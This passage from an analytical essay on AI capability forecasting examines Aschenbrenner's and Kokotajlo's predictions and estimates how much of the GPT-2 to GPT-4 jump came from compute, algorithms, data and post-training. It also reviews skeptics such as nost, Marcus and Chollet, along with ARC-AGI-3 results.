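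The comparison to a child also suggests what comes next. Aschenbrenner says that AI was developing about three times as fast as a child. Four years at that pace cover twelve years of childhood, say from age 5 to 17. Four more would take the high schooler to 29, when many people finish a PhD. We expect an expert next because we know what becomes of bright high schoolers, but nothing we know about the models themselves supports that expectation. Other facts about growing up suggest that progress could level off. If children kept growing for another twelve years at the rate they grew from age 5 to 17, they would end up almost two and a half meters tall, but people stop growing in their teens or soon after.

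Comparing GPT-4 to a smart high schooler also hides how uneven its abilities were. A teenager who passes AP calculus can play tic-tac-toe, which GPT-4 could not do properly, as Erdil pointed out in *AI Timelines*. No teenager knows as much law and biology as GPT-4 did. Aschenbrenner concedes that GPT-4 was "still somewhat uneven", but attributes most of its failures to a lack of tools and time to think. He may well be right about many of them. But if we credit the model's strengths to intelligence and blame its weaknesses on obstacles to using it, hardly any failure could show that the model was less intelligent than a smart high schooler.

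*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to Epoch AI's index as if they were models. Most people solve nearly all of certain visual puzzles but can only guess at PhD-level science questions, while many models do well on the science and badly on the puzzles. No single scale can place people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science. The analysis needed four scales, including one for abstract puzzles, one for scientific knowledge and one for long practical tasks. The data are also thin, since only 6% of the possible scores exist.

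### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Whether a model counts as superhuman on a test depends on which people it is compared with. GPQA is a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus answered about 60% correctly. Specialists scored about 80% in their own subjects, while scientists from other fields barely beat guessing, even with half an hour and a search engine.

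If "superhuman" means better than a typical person, the conclusion that the next models would be superhuman is true but uninteresting, because GPT-4 had already outscored most people on many exams.

If "superhuman" means better than the best expert, the size of the jump is decisive, because the next model has to improve from the level of a good exam candidate to the top of a field. Whether a model meets this standard also depends on the test. On one chemistry test in the four-axis analysis, specialists scored 43% and the best model 81%. The questions cover more chemistry than any one chemist knows, so the model's lead reflects wide recall more than skill at research.

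If "superhuman" means better than people at everything, one lasting weakness is enough to refute the claim. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Restricting the claim to mental work would exclude that example, but not the models' weakness at using a computer by sight. This meaning also fits badly with "in ways we cannot specify", because we could specify the model's abilities by naming any task.

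The full sentence makes most sense if the next model will beat the best experts at something, and nobody can say at what.

### Kokotajlo's six stages

In the 2023 *AI Timelines* dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario to make the future more concrete and asked how likely "AGI by 2027" would seem after each stage. He later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of his median forecast. The table gives the probabilities that Cotra and colleagues assigned to the stages.

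| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024 | A bigger, better model than GPT-4 reads screenshots and can type and click | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Late 2024 | Further training makes it a general assistant that works in the background, as big a sensation as ChatGPT | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025 | A still bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
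| 4. Late 2025 | The model keeps learning from its users, millions treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers reportedly get twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026 | The next version does basically all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Late 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's estimate rises fairly evenly, because the whole story seemed plausible to her and she mainly doubted the speed. Erdil's estimate barely changes until stage 5, then jumps from 30% to 95%.

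That leap depends on what "basically doing all the work by itself" means. Erdil took it to mean that AI was running the entire laboratory, which would already be AGI. Cotra had understood it to mean that AI was doing the research while people managed it. Erdil said that on her reading, the estimate would be far below 95% and might not rise at all. The participants complained that the stages were so vague that it would be hard to decide later whether they had happened. Someone also asked how the model in stage 3 had learned to play. Success at an unfamiliar kind of game would be evidence of transfer, which means using what was learned on one kind of task to do a very different one, but success after practice on similar games would be weak evidence. Kokotajlo agreed that he had written the scenario hastily.

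The complaint was justified, as an attempt to score the stages shows:

- **Stage 1 came in parts.** Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could read images and ranks slightly above GPT-4 in the table by Ho and colleagues, at 1.67 to 1.60. Anthropic has not said whether it was bigger. A Claude model that could type and click followed in October.
- **Stage 2 missed its date.** Around the turn of 2025, Cotra wrote that AI agents were improving at programming almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she still had no use for them herself, and nobody had produced the reliable assistant for booking flights and shopping that she had counted on.
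- **Stage 3 has no clear answer**, since the scenario names neither the games nor the training.
- **Stage 4 came late, at least in part.** METR's *Notes* include an argument from July 2026 that AI was plausibly more than doubling the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the code they added per day. Code is an uncertain guide to output, however. An earlier note found that about half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automatic tests was not good enough for the projects it was meant for.

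The later stages did not happen on schedule. In February 2026, when stage 5 was due, a METR forecast put the automation of 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

Kokotajlo was right about the direction, but his dates were too early. Judging whose probabilities were best is much harder. Each probability applies only if a stage happened as described and on schedule, so if a stage comes late or in parts, we can't infer what Cotra or Erdil should have believed afterward. Even "by 2027" could mean before that year begins or before it ends.

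### Can a forecast that names no ability fail?

Kokotajlo's stages had dates, so they could be proven wrong. A prediction that the next models will be superhuman in ways nobody can specify includes no dates or specific abilities to check. If a new model shows no superhuman skill, a believer can say that no one has found it yet. This is sometimes true, as with GPT-2, which had been better than people at predicting text for three years before Shlegeris and colleagues measured it. But if no result could contradict a prediction, a result that seems to agree with it gives it little support. Almost any model will also beat people at something if it is given enough tests.

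Eli Lifland worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, a later and much more detailed scenario. He says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific scenario can be worth working out even if it is unlikely. Jacob Steinhardt made specific predictions in 2023, listing abilities he expected a model to have in 2030.

A forecast can also be precise without naming any ability. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. That prediction could be wrong, but even if it is right, we won't know from the number what the model can do. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues for tracking named milestones instead, and for judging improvement by comparing samples of models' work side by side.

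The claim about unforeseen abilities could become testable if forecasters predicted how many there would be. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Before the next model appears, an independent group could choose 200 varied tasks, measure how well leading experts do them, and check where existing models already beat the experts. Forecasters would mark the tasks on which they expect the new model to overtake the experts. They might also predict that it will overtake them on at least ten unmarked tasks. If it did so on only two, that prediction would be wrong. If it overtook the experts on 50 tasks and forecasters had marked nearly all of them, the model would be superhuman in many ways, but people would have specified most of them beforehand.

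The choice of tasks would still affect the result. METR, for example, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and a set of only such tasks would produce many wins. The group would have to choose tasks for their importance to people, regardless of how easily models can do them. Even then, ten wins would not show that the jump was as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because a count of tasks is another benchmark score.

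## How much of the jump came from training compute?

Training compute was only one of the differences between GPT-2 and GPT-4, though people who extrapolate from past jumps credit those jumps to compute. Better algorithms and better-chosen text let OpenAI get more capability from each training operation. Post-training turned a program that continues documents into an assistant. People also got better at elicitation, which means getting a finished model to show what it can do, for example by asking it to write out its reasoning or letting it run code.

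If training compute produced most of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4, another hundredfold increase should produce a similar gain. The next gain will be smaller if much of the last one came from changes that developers can make only once.

### Aschenbrenner's accounting

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that raw compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He added one to two orders of magnitude for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He counted gains from unhobbling, which covers most post-training and elicitation, on top of that total but did not quantify them.

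OpenAI has not published its efficiency gains, so the figure for algorithms is partly a guess. Aschenbrenner started from an estimated trend of half an order of magnitude per year, which gives two orders of magnitude over four years. He set the lower end at one because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, which left only about two years for improvements to build up.

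Aschenbrenner also inferred from prices that algorithms had supplied roughly half of the growth in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at its launch as GPT-3 had. The cost of running a model depends largely on its number of parameters, which under the 2022 scaling law should grow by half as many orders of magnitude as compute. He called this calculation naive, and it is, because GPT-4 reportedly had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the unchanged price did not mean that the model had stayed the same size.

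His reasoning suggests that the two jumps had different causes. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came almost entirely from compute. If the whole algorithmic gain of 10 to 100 times came after GPT-3, then that gain and 64 times more raw compute together raised effective compute by 640 to 6,400 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Algorithms would account for 36% to 53% of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude. In that case, anyone who attributes GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundredfold increase in compute is expecting too much from the next hundredfold increase.

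### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

Researchers measure improvements in training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10.

The trend for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the size, training text and prediction error of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then took the 2022 scaling law and assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year:

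N_eff = N × e^(u(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(v(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and u and v are the rates of improvement. The team replaced N and D with N_eff and D_eff and looked for the values of u and v that best matched the measured errors. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate means that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 per year.

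The same study estimated how much scaling (larger models and more text) and greater efficiency each contributed to the fall in perplexity between particular models. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, scaling accounted for about 93% of the fall and efficiency for about 7%. Across all the comparisons, scaling accounted for 60% to 95%. The study could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text, and it did not cover post-training.

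The rate is much less certain than the first interval suggests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports that the interval for his own study, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64 times per year. The study also assumed that all developers use equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

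Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall guess of 20 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone has already reached. Developers can catch up by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so high catch-up rates are weak evidence of how the best model improves.

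### One big change came before GPT-2

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the trend. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

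The team then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. Correcting the balance between parameters and text, as the 2022 scaling law recommends, multiplied the gain by another 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and the transformer and the corrected balance account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

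GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are all transformers, so the largest of these gains cannot explain the differences between them. Without it, the remaining gains multiply to about 10 times (3.7 × 2.6). In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) also puts the gain from core algorithms since 2018 at probably under 10 times, though he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues and says he has never trained a language model.

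Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how the older method, used by Ho and colleagues, can mislead. Suppose every developer had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold as the models grew, the method would show a tenfold algorithmic gain, although nobody had improved an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their extrapolations. The efficiency of recent transformers improves by 63% each year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress is therefore a benefit of using more compute.

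These results come from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated them across at least four orders of magnitude of compute. The team also ran no experiments on the choice of training text.

### How much came from better text?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued from experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took seven published training recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe and a copy of its training text. They trained models on every combination of recipe and text and evaluated them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

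With compute held at 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newest text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and using the newest recipe helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over the six years, well short of the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

Their largest runs used about a four-hundredth of GPT-2's compute. Better text may matter less in larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre pages too. The comparison may also undervalue the recipes. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design went into keeping large training runs from failing. A change that saves no compute in a small model may still make it possible to train a large one.

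A program called nanochat provides a rough check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware better, 5 from algorithms and 8 from training text. The last two multiply to 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year. The split is a guess, but the yearly rate is close to the measured 1.57.

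The table applies these estimates to the roughly three and a half years between GPT-2's release and the end of GPT-4's pretraining. It uses a 5,000-fold increase in raw compute, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. With a halving time of 8.4 months, for example, there are five halvings in 42 months, which give a 32-fold gain, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. Raw compute then accounts for 3.7 of the total 5.2 orders of magnitude, or 71%.

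| Estimate | Gain from algorithms and text | Raw compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | about 5 times | 84% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the switch from LSTMs | about 10 times, not counting better text | 79% |
| Situational Awareness | 10 to 100 times | 65% to 79% |
| Ho and colleagues, original interval | 32 times (8 to 650) | 71% (57% to 81%) |
| Ho and colleagues, updated interval | 47 times (4 to 2 million) | 69% (37% to 86%) |

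In all the central estimates, raw compute accounts for at least two thirds of the growth in effective compute. Algorithms and text would contribute more than compute if they raised efficiency more than about 11-fold per year, which is well within the updated interval of 1.5 to 64. None of these figures includes post-training or tools.

### Changing one thing at a time

The clearest evidence on compute comes from models that differ only in size. Brown and colleagues trained smaller versions of GPT-3 with the same design on the same mix of text. One had 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. By the six-operations rule, training it took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training the full GPT-3 took more than 130 times as much. On the arithmetic problems that Wei and colleagues examined, the GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about ten times that of the 1.3-billion-parameter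 model. Since the method was the same, GPT-3's ability to add came from scale.

OpenAI has released no small versions of GPT-4, so outsiders can't repeat this comparison for the second jump. But OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and the forecast would probably have failed if scale had contributed little.

The opposite comparison keeps compute fixed and changes the method. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. Based on this and other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improved by two to five times per year. Better algorithms account for only part of the gain, because gpt-oss-20b also benefited from years of progress in text selection and post-training.

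The best evidence in Situational Awareness on the effect of post-training and tools comes from METR, which tested different versions of GPT-4 on tasks that a model must carry out by itself. The pretrained model completed 5% of them, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released completed 20%. Later post-training, tools and supporting software raised the figure to nearly 40%. All three versions used the same pretrained model, so the nearly eightfold increase did not come from more pretraining compute.

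Post-training helped a great deal with practical work, but RLHF made almost no difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, the kind of test that had made the model famous.

### Does unhobbling have a unit?

Aschenbrenner reports several unhobbling gains as multiples of compute. Human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as one over 100 times larger without it. On math and reasoning problems, having models write out intermediate steps helped as much as using more than 10 times the compute. Epoch AI surveyed techniques of this kind and found that they typically helped as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute on many benchmarks.

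Critics object that such gains cannot be added to orders of magnitude of compute. Byrnes lists RLHF, long reasoning and tools among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Aschenbrenner admits that they are hard to measure on the same scale as compute and algorithms, which is why he left them out of his total. But he also judges them to be of roughly similar magnitude, which assumes a common scale.

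A commenter under the post's first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, defended the common scale, arguing that if a small model with post-training performs as well as a large one without it, the difference in their compute measures what post-training is worth. This works one task at a time, but the answer changes with the task. RLHF was worth a more than 100-fold increase in compute in the ratings, but almost nothing on GPT-4's multiple-choice exams. An average would depend on the tasks chosen. For some tasks, no amount of compute is equivalent. For example, no amount of pretraining lets a model without web access look up this morning's news.

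A deeper difficulty is that post-training and size depend on each other. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* quotes Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic, as saying that the reason for scaling up was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Suppose that a small model completes 2% of METR's tasks with or without post-training. GPT-4 completed 5% without it and 20% with it.

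| | No post-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (invented) | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4 (measured) | 5% | 20% |

The total gain is 18 percentage points. If we increase the size first, size contributes 3 points and post-training 15. If we add post-training first, it contributes nothing and size contributes all 18. Both calculations are correct. Ho and colleagues handle the same problem by averaging over the possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. Here it would credit size with 10.5 points and post-training with 7.5. This shares the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what either would achieve alone.

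Some people in the industry credit pretraining for the gains, and others credit post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods are "mostly *harnessing*" an intelligence that comes from pretraining. But according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. Both accounts can be true if post-training needs a capable model to work on.

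### If half the gain does not repeat

Suppose that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 raised some ability by 10 points, and that each hundredfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If compute produced the whole gain, the next hundredfold increase should add another 10 points. If compute produced only 5 points and one-time changes produced the rest, the next increase should add 5 points plus whatever comes from new changes.

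| Source of the last 10 points | New improvements besides compute | Forecast for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| All from compute | None | 10 points |
| Half from compute | None | 5 points |
| Half from compute | Half as large as last time | 7.5 points |
| Half from compute | As large as last time | 10 points |
| Half from compute | Twice as large as last time | 15 points |

In the second row, gaining 10 points from compute alone would take two successive 100-fold increases, so GPT-4's successor would need 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁷.

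Some of the past gains were clearly one-time changes. Developers can correct the balance between parameters and text, or introduce RLHF, only once. Better filtering also has a limit, since most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were drawn from the same crawl of the web. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the dependence on scale is weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward.

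But a one-time change stays in place and can increase the gain from later compute. In the METR example, using the larger model added 3 points without post-training and 18 with it. The 5 points in the second row could therefore be too low even if nobody invents anything new.

Improvements can also arrive faster than they did before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that their loss before post-training fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected about a seventh of the later decline.

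Aschenbrenner's forecast of another jump by 2027 combined 100,000 times more effective compute with a second round of unhobbling, from chatbot to agent. The first round had been from text predictor to chatbot. He considered unhobbling about as important as compute, so a summary that mentions only compute leaves out a major part of his forecast.

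## Why did skeptics expect the next jump to be smaller or less useful?

The best-known skeptics mostly accepted that larger models would score better, but they disputed what the better scores would mean. In 2021, with only GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence, nost was among the first to argue this in detail.

### More able, or only more reliable?

nost held that most of the advance had already happened in the smallest of the new language models, and that scale mainly served to "de-noise" what those models could do. A bigger model wrote sensibly for longer, but sooner or later it produced something just as absurd. In one sample, GPT-3 recited a Wikipedia article about a Harry Potter film, killed off the headmaster Dumbledore, had him turn up alive in the hospital wing, and finished with an amateur film review. nost expected GPT-4 to do this kind of thing a little less often.

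The main evidence came from the GPT-3 paper, which compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older Google transformer about 500 times smaller. Developers had fine-tuned BERT-Large, which means training it further on examples of each test. GPT-3 had only solved examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, and did about as well as BERT-Large on most tests. According to nost, either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts brought out, or making the model about 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence.

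nost could not rule out hidden ability, because prompting measures ability badly. An experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end of it. Prompting a pretrained model offers nothing comparable. Pretraining rewards only a likely continuation of the text, and since people often get things wrong, the likeliest continuation of a question may be a wrong answer. Fine-tuning works more like the food, because it rewards the behavior that the experimenter is looking for.

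Prompting can also exaggerate the gains from scale. The pseudonymous researcher janus examined GPT-3's failures at translating French without any examples. It often produced an empty line or repeated the French sentence. When it did attempt a translation, it seemed to do about as well as it did with examples. So the examples had shown GPT-3 that someone wanted a translation, rather than teaching it any French. Larger models are better both at guessing what the user wants and at doing it, and a test score measures the two together.

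nost found a similar problem in a claim about small models. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters took every US president to be George Washington, while those with 3 billion understood the order. nost gave GPT-2 models a list of the presidents with their dates in office, and looked at the probabilities they assigned to each next name. Even when a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. The knowledge had built up gradually, although a test that counted only first guesses would have shown a leap.

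In November 2021, nost published the draft with notes correcting some of its claims. The draft had said that nobody knew what GPT-3 could really do. In one note, nost calls this wrong because a March 2021 paper had introduced P-tuning, in which training adjusts the prompt itself, as a set of numbers instead of words. With P-tuning, GPT models could compete with BERTs of similar size on a standard set of language tests. That suggests ordinary prompts had been hiding much of what GPT models could do, though nost knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3. In another note, nost corrects the claim that scale almost never "flips a switch", since early BIG-Bench results included two tasks on which models improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

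These corrections greatly weaken the BERT comparison, which was unfair to GPT-3. Opinion on GPT-3 also changed quickly. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the consensus in May 2020 was that the GPT-3 paper was a disappointment, a word nost had also used. Half a year later, the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were saying they had expected its success.

GPT-4's exam results then counted against nost's forecast that larger models would be no smarter in kind. The idea that scale brings reliability has held up better, but reliability matters more than nost suggested. Gwern had to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but only about five of GPT-3's. As the fifty-step example showed, a model that is only more reliable than its predecessor can finish long tasks that the predecessor almost never could.

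### Marcus's trick questions

Gary Marcus thought that language models lacked an internal model of how objects and people behave, and that no amount of text would supply one. After his tests of GPT-2, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a second set of failures, from GPT-3, in August 2020. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks a glass of cranberry juice that has a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

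Scott Alexander tried the same questions on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they were graded. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave it 4.5. The half point was for the prompt about the lawyer, because the new answer still had him wearing the bathing suit but recognized that it was not normal court attire. Alexander saw a cycle in which critics find trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model does them, and the critics find slightly less trivial ones. He argued that failures which disappear within a year or two are poor evidence of a permanent limit, but he did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong.

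Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the individual examples had improved but the general problems had not. Davis also noticed a flaw in the test: Alexander had tried only questions that the older models got wrong, so he could not have detected any that the newer one had started to get wrong. Because these models choose their words partly at random, even an unchanged model would get some of its old failures right on a second attempt. When Davis ran the full set of questions from August 2020, the newer version did only modestly better overall and did worse on some.

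Marcus then offered to bet that, if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he expected the same. GPT-4 did have such failures, including its trouble with tic-tac-toe, but since both men had predicted them, they don't show whose view was right.

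Marcus and Alexander disagreed mainly over whether the errors would keep shrinking until few were left. In Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander compared the models' parameter counts with a guess at the size of the human brain, which he called irresponsible. On that guess, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how this showed that a still larger model would fail. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would conclude from the child's mistakes that the child lacked a part of the brain that adults have. Alexander suspected that human logical reasoning also grows out of layers of pattern-matching, but he put the chance of this at close to even.

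He ended with forecasts that later events could test:

| Alexander's forecast in 2022 | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% |
| By 2030, a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% |
| The first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
| It will, and nobody will have deliberately added symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favors | 66% |
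| It will, and it will need no major new idea at all | 40% |

Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had overstated his position by writing that GPT's failures "prove" that statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander's post now says they "provide evidence" for this.

A separate bet gave a clearer result. In 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could not arrange a sphere, a cube and a pyramid of different colors on a table as a prompt described. A reader thought that putting parts together correctly required real understanding, and Alexander bet him $100 that AI would master such prompts by June 2025. Alexander declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten. As he had with GPT-3, Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the specific prompts now worked but denied that this solved the general problem.

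The record supports Alexander on every example that anyone wrote down. Marcus's general claim is harder to judge, partly because it was about only one method. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, evidently by Marcus, restates it as "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". After GPT-4, developers went beyond pure scaling by adding long reasoning, tools and much more reinforcement learning, so even if the claim is correct, it is little help in predicting what the next models would do.

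### Can a model learn a game that nobody has explained?

The AI researcher François Chollet raised an objection close to Marcus's. He held that language models recall patterns from their training and apply them, so they do well on whatever resembles the training text and badly on anything really new. On this view, a larger model would store more patterns but be no better at adapting. Chollet devised the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure the ability to adapt. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle needs its own rule, so memorized answers are useless.

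ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the public contests, entrants' programs run offline on limited hardware.

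| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, contest | 2025 winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest | 2026 winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, contest | 2026 winner | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
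| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Because of the gap between the scores, the technology journalist Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the software for the near-perfect result. But preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the rules of a game, and with the standard harness Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol.

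The harness does show that a low score can be misleading. OpenAI had not understood why Sol did so badly on simple puzzle games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official table had got past the first. nost's complaint about prompting applies here too, since the test had partly measured the conditions under which the model worked.

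These results contradict the claim that models can't adapt to novelty, at least for problems of this kind. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, which would be hard to do by blind trial and error. Its notes described each game as a set of logical rules in its own shorthand. The process is easier to see in one of the contest entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes this system, which is built on an open model and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The system tries a few moves, then writes down which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. Its parameters don't change in response to the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in its files and current context.

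Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus accepted reports of "a genuine advance" and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model built symbolic models of the world, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade.

Whether Astra supports Marcus's view or Alexander's depends on where the symbols came from. If OpenAI's engineers built in a symbolic component, Marcus was right about the method. If Astra learned to write down rules during training, it better fits Alexander's view that logic develops from pattern-matching. ARC Prize says that Astra developed the shorthand itself, which supports Alexander, but Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works.

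Some of Chollet's objection remains. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and small puzzle games cover very few skills. Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped some of the systems. Frieder used reinforcement learning to prepare one of the selected submissions for each contest, and concludes that the high scores came from many complementary choices rather than any single one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's results, calls the science of whether models reason "far from settled".

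### Erdil's forty years

In a 2023 dialogue by Cotra and colleagues, another participant asked Ege Erdil to imagine a model that had trained on platform games, adventures and visual novels, and then became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour. Erdil said he would probably move substantially toward shorter timelines. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is similar because the games were unfamiliar and unexplained, but they were all turn-based puzzles, a smaller leap than from visual novels to a shooting game.

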